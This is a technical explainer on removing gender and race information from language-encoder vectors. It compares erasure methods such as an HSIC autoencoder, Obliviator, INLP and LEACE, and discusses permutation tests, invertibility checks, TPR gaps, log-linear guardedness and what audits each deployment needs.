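The first term is the reconstruction error. Since the decoder receives gender separately, the encoder can leave gender out of T without worsening reconstruction. But this term doesn't penalise an encoder that keeps gender in T, so the erasure depends entirely on the HSIC term. Simai and colleagues set λ = 5 for their main results. After training, T is the erased vector, and the encoder can compute it without a gender label.

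The method needs neither profession labels nor an adversary. On BERT vectors of biographies, 500 passes through the data took 549 seconds, while Simai and colleagues estimate that 15 rounds of unsupervised Obliviator take about 1,500 seconds on the same type of processor.

### The theorem and its main assumption

Simai and colleagues prove that if reconstruction is perfect and T is independent of gender, then T keeps as much information about X as any gender-independent function of X can. The proof takes four steps:

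I(X; T) = I(X, Z; T)

= I(Z; T) + I(X; T | Z)

= I(X; T | Z)

= H(X | Z) − H(X | T, Z).

The first line holds because T is computed from X alone, so once we know X, gender tells us nothing more about T. The second line is the chain rule for information. Independence makes I(Z; T) zero, which gives the third line, and the last line is the definition of conditional mutual information. The data fix H(X | Z), so keeping more information about X requires lowering H(X | T, Z), the uncertainty that remains about X given T and gender. If T and gender together determine X exactly, this uncertainty is zero and I(X; T) reaches its maximum, H(X | Z).

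To conclude that T keeps everything except gender, Simai and colleagues must also assume that X = f(U, Z), where U stands for everything worth keeping. They further assume that U is independent of Z and that each combination of U and Z gives a different X. Then H(X | Z) = H(U), and T keeps all of U.

The weak point is the assumption that U is independent of gender. In the earlier dataset, there are equally many women and men, 90% of women are nurses and 90% of men are surgeons. Suppose that X contains only profession and gender, and that T is 1 for people in the profession more common for their gender and 0 for everyone else. T is 1 for 90% of the women and 90% of the men, so it is independent of gender. The decoder can work out profession from T and gender, so reconstruction is perfect. T therefore meets both conditions of the theorem, and it contains 0.47 bits of information about X, the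 maximum possible for a representation independent of gender. But half of the people with T = 1 are nurses and half are surgeons, and the same is true of those with T = 0, so a classifier given only T can't predict profession better than chance.

Real biographies contain much more than this, and gender and profession are less closely linked in them. Simai and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is idealised, and they tested weaker versions in their simulation. When the correlation between the attribute's underlying score and the variable to be kept was 0.5 or less, most of that variable could still be recovered after erasure.

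Such correlations affect Obliviator too. In an experiment on tweets, Akbari and colleagues used it to erase race until probes predicted race with only 55% accuracy. Sentiment accuracy barely changed, from 75.4% to 74.5%, when race and sentiment were unrelated in the data. It fell from 72.4% to 57.8% when 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones were in African-American English.

The theorem also assumes perfect reconstruction and exact independence, which training may never achieve. Simai and colleagues prove separately that if small changes in X never correspond to large changes in U, a small reconstruction error means that little of U has been lost. They prove nothing comparable for imperfect independence, so when HSIC is small but not zero, no theorem limits how well a classifier can predict gender.

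### What erasure costs on Bias in Bios

Before erasure, classifiers predict profession from BERT's vectors with about 80% accuracy. Simai and colleagues compared how much of that accuracy remains when different methods reduce accuracy at predicting gender to roughly the same level.

| Encoder | Gender accuracy after erasure | Profession accuracy, autoencoder | Profession accuracy, Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
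| BERT | about 56% | about 74% | about 56% unsupervised, 61% supervised |
| GPT-2 | about 58% | about 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek | about 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
| LLaMA | about 63% | about 81% | 66–74% |

For BERT, the autoencoder loses about 6 points of profession accuracy, and the two variants of Obliviator lose about 24 and 19. Most of Obliviator's loss is therefore avoidable at this level of hiding gender, and comes from how the method decides what to keep. The autoencoder does better than even the supervised variant, which has the profession labels.

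The autoencoder's developers made this comparison and reported the best of five training runs. Akbari and colleagues had reported only a mild drop in profession accuracy for supervised Obliviator on DeepSeek's vectors, but in Simai and colleagues' test that accuracy reached at most about 70%. Still, the gap of 13 to 18 points on BERT is too large for the choice of run to explain.

Even with the autoencoder, hiding the remaining gender information lowers profession accuracy somewhat. Extending the autoencoder's training from 200 to 500 passes lowered gender accuracy from 60.4% to 54.7% and profession accuracy from 76.3% to 72.3%. Increasing λ above 5 erased little more gender information.

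### The permutation test

On real data, the HSIC estimate is almost never exactly zero, even if vectors and labels are independent. Simai and colleagues therefore compared the estimate for their erased tweet vectors with the values computed with shuffled labels. Such a permutation test rejects independence if fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a value at least as high as the true labels do.

The eight people from before can be divided into four women and four men in 70 ways. Only the true division and the one with every gender swapped give an HSIC as high as 0.097. The p-value is therefore 2/70, or 2.9%, so the test rejects independence with just eight people, even though the two groups have the same mean.

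Simai and colleagues ran the test on held-out tweets, with 500 shuffles per sample. With 5,000 tweets per sample, the test rejected independence from race in 13 of 20 samples for DIAL-Mention and 10 of 20 for DIAL-Sentiment. If the vectors were independent of race, ten or more rejections in 20 samples would happen about once in 90 million tries. The erasure still greatly reduced the dependence. Allowing for sampling error, HSIC was at least 84 times lower than for BERT's original vectors on DIAL-Mention and at least 67 times lower on DIAL-Sentiment.

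On DIAL-Sentiment, the permutation test detected dependence that hardly showed in probe accuracy. The best additional probe scored only one point above the 63.1% baseline. HSIC compares whole distributions instead of counting correct guesses, so it can detect information that seldom changes the best guess.

The test has a weakness, though. The encoder was trained to lower HSIC with a Gaussian kernel, and the test also measured HSIC with a Gaussian kernel on the vectors. A low score is therefore partly like a training adversary performing at chance, because training aimed for exactly that result. The held-out tweets rule out memorisation, but they don't show how the vectors would do on a different measure. A tester should repeat the permutation test with much narrower and wider kernels and at least one other type of kernel, using a stricter threshold to account for the extra tests.

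Simai and colleagues report this test only for race. For gender on *Bias in Bios*, their evidence comes from probes. Anyone with the erased vectors could easily run the test for gender, since the standard test split has enough biographies for 19 separate samples of 5,000.

### The inversion check

A tester who knows that an erasure map is invertible can rule out removal without any statistics, because an invertible map can't remove information. Suppose the map g turns each vector x into g(x), and h reverses it, so h(g(x)) = x. If a classifier c predicts gender from the original vectors, applying h and then c to the mapped vectors gives the same predictions, so every accuracy that was possible before is still possible. Mutual information is also unchanged. Processing a vector can't add information about gender Z, so I(g(X); Z) ≤ I(X; Z). But X can be computed from g(X), so I(X; Z) ≤ I(g(X);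 Z), and the two are equal.

In Simai and colleagues' toxicity experiment, undoing an invertible map raised probe accuracy from 71.3% to 84.9%. The map and its inverse consist only of multiplications and additions, which the first layer of an MLP can perform. The probe could therefore have learned to undo the map, so the 13.6-point gap is due to a failure in its training.

The proof covers only maps that apply the same rule to every vector. Suppose women's numbers follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and men's follow one with mean 3 and standard deviation 2. Subtracting 3 from each man's number and halving the result makes the two distributions identical. This step is reversible, but someone who sees only the resulting numbers can't tell which ones to change back, so the gender information is gone.

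Erasure rules that depend on the label can also add information. Two other methods in the toxicity experiment shift vectors by a fixed amount. Probes reached 99.2% and 100% accuracy after these shifts, compared with 86.8% on untouched vectors. Shifting every vector equally could hardly have raised accuracy this much, so the experimenters presumably shifted vectors according to their labels, which made the toxic texts easier to identify.

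Many maps have no exact inverse but can be approximately reversed. Saillenfest and Lemberger criticise FaRM and KRaM for learning invertible functions that become only nearly non-invertible during training. An outsider with access to such a map could run any collection of texts through the encoder and the map, then train a second network to predict the original vectors from the erased ones. This requires no gender labels. Probes trained on the reconstructed vectors may find gender information that was harder to extract from the erased ones.

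The autoencoder's decoder is a network of this kind. When Simai and colleagues decoded everyone's T with the same gender label, a new profession classifier reached 80.0% on the decoded vectors. These vectors depend only on T, yet classifiers trained directly on T reached only about 74%. If the same trained model produced both figures, decoding made profession easier to extract, and it might do the same for gender. Anyone testing such a method should therefore run gender probes on the decoded vectors too.

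A map can be irreversible and still preserve gender information. For example, dropping one number from a vector is irreversible, but the remaining numbers may still reveal gender. In the toxicity experiment, the autoencoder's decoded vectors could not be mapped back to the originals, yet probes still reached 77.1%, above the 71.4% achievable from topic alone.

### Why a sample can't prove independence

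A large enough HSIC or probe accuracy can refute independence, because it would be very unlikely if vectors and labels were independent. But no finite sample, however large, can prove independence, even with a perfect test.

Suppose a test wrongly rejects independence at most 5% of the time. We divide the space of possible vectors into a trillion equally likely cells, which takes only about 40 rounds of halving. We then toss a coin once for each cell and let the result decide the gender of everyone whose vector falls into it, so that the vector completely determines gender.

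In a sample of 98,344 people, the size of the *Bias in Bios* test split, the chance that at least two share a cell is about 0.5%. If no two do, their genders come from separate coin tosses, exactly as they would under independence. Averaged over all possible results of the trillion tosses, the test can therefore reject independence at most about 5.5% of the time. So for at least one set of results, it will nearly always miss the dependence, even though anyone who knew those results could name everyone's gender correctly. A larger sample doesn't help, because the same argument works with more cells.

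An ordinary text encoder is unlikely to produce such a pattern. Akbari and colleagues explicitly assume that any dependence is smooth, so that people with similar vectors tend to have similar chances of being male. Under this assumption, a low HSIC in a large sample is good evidence that little dependence remains. But the assumption is least safe for an encoder trained for hundreds of passes to lower HSIC. Such an encoder can lower HSIC without removing gender information, by mixing men's and women's vectors too finely for the kernel to detect.

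## What the remaining gender information does to later decisions

No test on a finite sample can rule out every trace of gender, so it matters how the remaining traces affect later decisions. A successful probe shows that vectors encode gender, meaning that some classifier can predict it from them. Whether a system uses gender also depends on the layer that turns the vectors into decisions. Suppose gender shows only in the tenth number of each vector, and a hiring model gives that number zero weight. A probe could then identify every woman, but that number would not affect the model's decisions.

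### The TPR gap

The usual way to look for such use is to compare how well a classifier works for women and for men. For a profession y, the TPR gap is

gap(y) = P(Ŷ = y | woman, Y = y) − P(Ŷ = y | man, Y = y),

where Y is a person's true profession and Ŷ is the predicted one. TPR stands for true positive rate, the share of a profession's members that the classifier recognises.

Suppose a dataset has 850 male and 150 female surgeons, and a classifier recognises 765 of the men (90%) and 105 of the women (70%), a gap of −20 points. Women make up 15% of the surgeons but only 12% of those the classifier recognises, so a recruiter who relied on the classifier would see a profession even more male than it is.

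Ravfogel and colleagues combine the gaps for all professions into one number by squaring them, averaging the squares and taking the square root. If the gap is −20 points for surgeons and +10 points for nurses, the result is √((20² + 10²)/2), or about 15.8 points. A plain average would be −5 points, because the two gaps partly cancel.

A small gap is worth little without good accuracy. A classifier that calls everyone a professor has a gap of zero for every profession.

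Demographic parity, a different standard, requires the classifier to give each label to the same share of women and men, whatever their true professions. If 90% of women and 10% of men are nurses, a perfect classifier has no TPR gap but violates demographic parity by 80 points.

### What erasure did to the gap

Ravfogel and colleagues trained a profession classifier on *Bias in Bios*, applied the within-profession variant of INLP to its input vectors, and retrained the classifier. They did this for word counts, sums of word vectors, and BERT vectors.

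| Input | Profession accuracy | Combined TPR gap | Correlation of the gap with the share of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 78.2% → 80.1% | 0.203 → 0.124 | 0.894 → 0.670 |
| Word vectors | 78.1% → 73.0% | 0.184 → 0.089 | 0.896 → 0.425 |
| BERT | 80.9% → 75.2% | 0.184 → 0.095 | 0.883 → 0.470 |

With BERT, the gap fell by about half and accuracy by 5.7 points. The last column shows whether the classifier favours whichever gender is more common in a profession. INLP weakened that pattern but did not remove it. For word vectors, De-Arteaga and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.71 after deleting names and pronouns from the biographies. INLP reached 0.425 with those words still in the text.

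A classifier that uses word counts has a separate weight for each word, so we can also see which weights changed. The weights of "ms.", "mr.", "his" and "her" changed most, as one would hope. The weights of some words that seem unrelated to gender also changed a lot, and Ravfogel and colleagues suspect chance correlations in the data.

They also ran an experiment on tweets, with race as the protected attribute, in which they controlled how strongly race correlated with sentiment. At a ratio of 80/20, African-American English made up 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones.

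| Ratio | Sentiment accuracy | TPR gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 76% → 75% | 0.19 → 0.16 |
| 60/40 | 78% → 74% | 0.29 → 0.22 |
| 70/30 | 81% → 66% | 0.38 → 0.24 |
| 80/20 | 84% → 67% | 0.45 → 0.15 |

At 80/20, a classifier that used only dialect would get 80% of the sentiment labels right, so some of the original 84% accuracy probably came from this shortcut. Losing the shortcut alone should have lowered accuracy to about 76%, the accuracy at 50/50. It fell to 67%, which suggests that the projection also removed information about sentiment, or that the network had learned less about sentiment because the shortcut was available.

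Akbari and colleagues report larger reductions for their nonlinear method, Obliviator. The combined gap fell from 0.157 to 0.046 on frozen BERT vectors of biographies, and from 0.152 to 0.066 on DeepSeek's vectors. They don't report profession accuracy with these figures, so some of the improvement may come from the classifier becoming less accurate for everyone.

Their figures for demographic parity are less reassuring. Averaged over the 28 professions, the difference between the shares of women and men who receive a label fell only from 0.0204 to 0.0147 with BERT. These numbers look tiny because the average profession has under 4% of the people. If the average counts all professions equally, one can convert it into the accuracy of guessing gender from the predicted profession alone, with women and men weighted equally:

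½ + 28 × 0.0147 / 4 = 60.3%.

Before erasure, the same calculation gives 64.3%. It would give 50% under independence, so the vectors still carried gender information after erasure. Either the erasure was incomplete, or the probes missed gender information that affected the predictions of an ordinary profession classifier. For race on DIAL-Mention, by contrast, the difference fell from 0.219 to 0.006, close to what independence requires.

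### More erasure does not always mean a smaller gap

In their own experiment with unbalanced tweets, Akbari and colleagues measured the gap at several stages of erasure. These are the results at 80/20:

| Accuracy of race probes | Sentiment accuracy | TPR gap | Difference in the share labelled happy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | 72.4% | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 75% | 70.4% | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| 65% | 64.1% | 0.09 | 0.02 |
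| 55% | 57.8% | 0.09 | 0.07 |

The last stage lowered sentiment accuracy by six points without changing the TPR gap. In the 50/50 dataset, the gap also stopped falling at 0.09, even though race and sentiment were unrelated there.

Akbari and colleagues expected independence to improve fairness measures in general, but it guarantees only demographic parity. The TPR gap can be as large as possible even when the vectors are independent of gender. For example, suppose 90% of 600 women are nurses and the rest are surgeons, with the proportions reversed for 400 men. The gap can then reach its maximum with the earlier representation, which is 1 for people in the profession more common for their gender and 0 for everyone else.

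A classifier that predicts "nurse" for 1 and "surgeon" for 0 classifies every woman correctly and every man incorrectly. Its accuracy is 60%, compared with 58% for always predicting "nurse", so training for accuracy would select it. It correctly identifies all 540 female nurses and none of the 40 male nurses, a TPR gap of 100 percentage points. An auditor who cares about this gap therefore has to measure it directly, no matter how well the erasure works.

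### What a linear layer can recover

INLP's developers argued in 2020 that a linear last layer cannot use a linearly guarded attribute. In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) test this argument by examining whether someone who sees only the layer's predictions can work out gender from them. They call vectors log-linearly guarded if logistic regression can extract almost no usable information about gender from them. They find that the argument holds, with conditions, for a layer that chooses between two labels but fails for one that chooses among more.

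With two labels, the layer answers "yes" if θ · x + φ is positive and "no" otherwise. Someone who guesses gender from the answer can guess "male" only for "yes", guess "male" only for "no", or always guess the same gender. Each of these rules is a linear classifier on the vectors. For example, guessing "male" only for "yes" means guessing "male" only when θ · x + φ is positive. So if no linear classifier can predict gender from the vectors, none of these rules can succeed.

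The proof requires the classifiers to output only two probabilities, δ and 1 − δ, depending on which side of the boundary a vector lies. Equal group averages are enough to prevent ordinary logistic regression from predicting gender, but not always enough to prevent these classifiers from doing so. Although the averages were equal in the earlier interview example, a two-probability classifier with the employer's cut-off could have predicted gender from the score.

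The version of the result that uses accuracy is easier to apply. Suppose that women and men are equally common and that no linear classifier predicts gender with more than 50% + ε accuracy. Let a be the share of men who get a "yes" and b the share of women. Guessing "male" for every "yes" is right with probability

½a + ½(1 − b) = ½ + (a − b)/2,

so a − b is at most 2ε. If the best linear classifier reaches 51%, no yes-or-no linear layer can select men and women at rates more than two points apart. In the interview example, the best linear accuracy was 62%, which allows a difference of 24 points, and the actual difference, between 30% of the men and 6% of the women, was exactly that.

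This result concerns demographic parity, but the same reasoning applies to the TPR gap within a single profession. Among true nurses, with women and men weighted equally, guessing gender from whether the system predicts "nurse" has an accuracy of 50% plus half the TPR gap. A gap of 18 points therefore lets anyone who sees the predictions guess a nurse's gender with 59% accuracy. Conversely, if no classifier of the relevant kind can exceed 53% accuracy among nurses, no system of that kind can have a gap above 6 points for nurses. Probing within professions is therefore the relevant test for the TPR gap, while probing the whole dataset is relevant to demographic parity.

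The argument for linear layers does not hold when there are more than two labels. Suppose that the vectors form four equally large clusters around (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1), and that the people in the first and third clusters are men and the others are women. The average vector for each gender is (0, 0), so logistic regression learns nothing about gender. A later layer could have four labels, with the four cluster centres as its weight vectors. For a person at (1, 1), the scores are 2, 0, −2 and 0, so the layer picks the first label. It likewise gives each of the other clusters its own label, so the labels reveal everyone's gender.

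Each of the four scores is linear and has the same average for women and men, but picking the largest score is a nonlinear step that reveals gender. If the labels were professions, the layer would assign every man to one of two professions and every woman to one of the other two.

Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell applied R-LACE to BERT's vectors of biographies. For 15 random pairs of professions, they then trained linear layers to tell the two professions apart and measured how much the predictions revealed about gender. The predictions revealed much less than the original vectors did. Two-label layers trained specifically to reveal gender revealed more, so the erasure had not carried over perfectly to new people, but they still revealed much less than the original vectors.

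With four to eight labels, such adversarial layers recovered almost all the gender information. These labels did not stand for professions. They were trained to expose gender, which makes the set-up close to an MLP probe with four to eight hidden units. The experiment shows how much a multiclass layer could reveal, but ordinary profession classifiers may reveal far less. The 60% calculated above from Obliviator's results gives an idea of how much a real classifier with 28 labels passes on.

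### Training a new layer on a debiased encoder

A system can also rely less on gender while its encoder still represents it. Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) show this with RoBERTa, an encoder similar to BERT, in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*. They trained only a linear profession layer on top of the unchanged encoder, first on the original biographies and then on a subsample with equally many women and men in each profession. The correlation between the TPR gap and the share of women fell from 0.84 to 0.16, and accuracy rose slightly, from 82.4% to 83.1%. Because the encoder produced the same vectors in both cases, the whole improvement came from how the last layer used them.

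Such an improvement disappears when the layer is replaced. In their main experiment, Orgad and colleagues trained the encoder and layer together on biographies altered by subsampling, oversampling (repeating examples until the genders are balanced), or scrubbing (deleting names and gendered words). They then froze each encoder and trained a new layer on the original, unbalanced data. None of these treatments is an erasure map, but the same test can be used on erased vectors.

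Compression measures how easily a probe can extract gender. It is the number of bits needed to transmit the gender labels without the vectors, divided by the number needed with them. Higher values mean gender is easier to extract.

| Training data | Compression | Gap correlation, first layer | Gap correlation, new layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Oversampled | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
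| Subsampled | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Scrubbed | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Most of the bias returned in the subsampled model once it had the new layer, although subsampling had looked like by far the best treatment before that. Subsampling had hardly changed the compression, a sign that gender was still easy to extract from the encoder. Oversampling made gender easier to extract, and after retraining, the oversampled model was more biased than the untreated one.

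Gender information was hardest to extract from the scrubbed model, and retraining had almost no effect on it. But the model's correlation was about 0.7 before and after retraining, so the difficulty of extracting gender did not make its decisions fair. Its gaps were smaller, with absolute values that summed to 1.99 across all professions with the new layer, compared with 2.48 for the untreated model.

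Across all the trained models, differences in compression explained only 5% of the variation in these summed gaps before retraining, but 45% afterwards. The probe therefore gives little help in predicting the decisions of a finished system, and more in predicting what a new layer may do with the same encoder. The link was weaker for another encoder, DeBERTa, where the share rose from zero to 20%. With both encoders, the share fell after retraining for only one measure, the summed gap in false positives. For RoBERTa, it fell from 35% to 5%.

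The pattern also depends on the task. Orgad and colleagues ran the same test on coreference resolution, in which a model works out whom a pronoun refers to. They measured how much better the model did on sentences that fit stereotypes about professions than on those that contradict them. Adding copies of the training sentences with male words swapped for female ones reduced this difference from 6.6 to 2.3 points. Training a new layer on the original data raised it to 3.7, still well below the untreated model's 6.1. On this task, compression explained 82% of the variation before retraining and 71% afterwards.

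*The Impact of Intrinsic Debiasing on Downstream Tasks* (2024) likewise warns that bias in representations and bias in a task need not go together, and that bias can return when people use a debiased model for another task.

### Does the model use what the probe finds?

The TPR gap shows that a classifier treats two groups differently, but not which information in the vectors is responsible. One way to find out is to erase specific information and see whether the model's behavior changes. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) did this for grammatical properties in BERT, using INLP to remove a property from the final vectors and then passing the result to BERT's word-prediction layer. If the predictions get worse, the model may have been using the property.

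As a control, Elazar and colleagues removed an equal number of random directions, as Dobrzeniecka and colleagues later did. Before erasure, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy (majority baseline) | Words correct after erasure | Words correct after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% (59.3%) | 94.2% | 93.8% |
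| Names of people, places etc. | 133 | 93.5% (86.1%) | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 264 | 92.3% (31.8%) | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 585 | 89.5% (13.2%) | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Grammatical role | 738 | 76.0% (11.4%) | 7.1% | 12.3% |

The vectors encode where phrases start, and a linear probe finds this information easily. Erasing it did not harm word prediction, so the word-prediction layer evidently does not need it.

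The results for grammatical role show why the control matters. Erasing it lowered BERT's word-prediction accuracy by 87 points, but random removal lowered it by 82. INLP had deleted 738 of 768 dimensions, leaving little information of any kind. When the experimenters hid the words that BERT had to predict, as in its training, accuracy was 4.7% after either erasure or random removal. Elazar and colleagues still count grammatical role among the properties that matter for word prediction, but these figures hardly support that conclusion.

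They also report that probe accuracy did not correlate with the damage from erasure, but with only six properties, only a very strong correlation would show up. The phrase-start result is better evidence that a model can encode a property without using it.

The random-removal control doesn't rule out that INLP removed something correlated with the property, which is the problem Kumar and colleagues found with gender and profession. Elazar and colleagues test for this with a second control, in which they append the true value of the erased property to each vector and retrain the word-prediction layer. If accuracy recovers, the loss of that property can account for the damage. Accuracy recovered from 12.3% to 92.7% for the 45 parts of speech, but only to 73.8% for grammatical role, so erasing grammatical role had also removed other information. Retraining with the extra labels adds three or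 four points by itself, so a recovery that small isn't evidence that losing the property caused the damage.

The paper does not study gender, but its method transfers easily. A tester can run the trained profession classifier on the same biographies with and without gender erasure, keeping its weights fixed, and compare the TPR gaps and individual predictions. LEACE suits this test better than INLP because it needs to remove only one direction for binary gender, and removing one random direction out of 768 should change almost nothing. Overall accuracy is too coarse a measure because gains on women can cancel out losses on men.

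If the predictions change and the controls come out as expected, the classifier was using something that the erasure removed. If the predictions stay the same, that is evidence that the classifier was not using gender, but only if the remaining layers cannot recover gender in another way. A nonlinear layer may rely on patterns that linear erasure did not remove.

### Which claim for which deployment

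If the erased vectors go straight into a linear layer that nobody will retrain, and only its decisions leave the system, an MLP probe that recovers gender is no reason to reject the system, because the vectors may encode gender in ways the layer cannot use. The owner should test the decisions themselves on new people, reporting TPR gaps for each profession, selection rates and accuracy. For a yes-or-no decision, linear guardedness measured by accuracy also limits the difference in selection rates. It gives no such limit with more than two labels, so the owner then has to rely on the test of actual decisions. If the system passes its scores to another program, that program counts as a further layer.

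An audit of one layer does not show how a later layer will behave. If the owner expects to retrain a yes-or-no linear layer, linear guardedness is more useful than an audit because it covers every such layer, provided that new people resemble those in the test. For a retrained layer with many labels, or for any nonlinear layer, the guardedness claim has to cover nonlinear classifiers. The tester should run the full set of nonlinear probes, both on everyone and within each profession. Orgad and colleagues' test is also worth repeating. The tester trains the kind of layer that future users are likely to add, without balancing the training data, and measures its TPR gap. It is better to train the layer several times and report the worst result.

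Releasing vectors to strangers requires the strongest claim, that the vectors are independent of gender, because the owner can't control which classifiers people train on them or for what purpose. Tests can support this claim but not prove it, and even if it holds across the whole dataset, outsiders who know something else about the people may still be able to infer gender. In the example with 600 women and 400 men, a stranger who knows that someone is a nurse can tell their gender exactly from the representation, because among nurses 1 means a woman and 0 means a man. Before a release, the tester should therefore also give the probes whatever outsiders are likely to know, such as job titles. If the probes can then predict gender, the owner can keep the vectors private and offer only the decisions of a fixed layer, which are much easier to audit.
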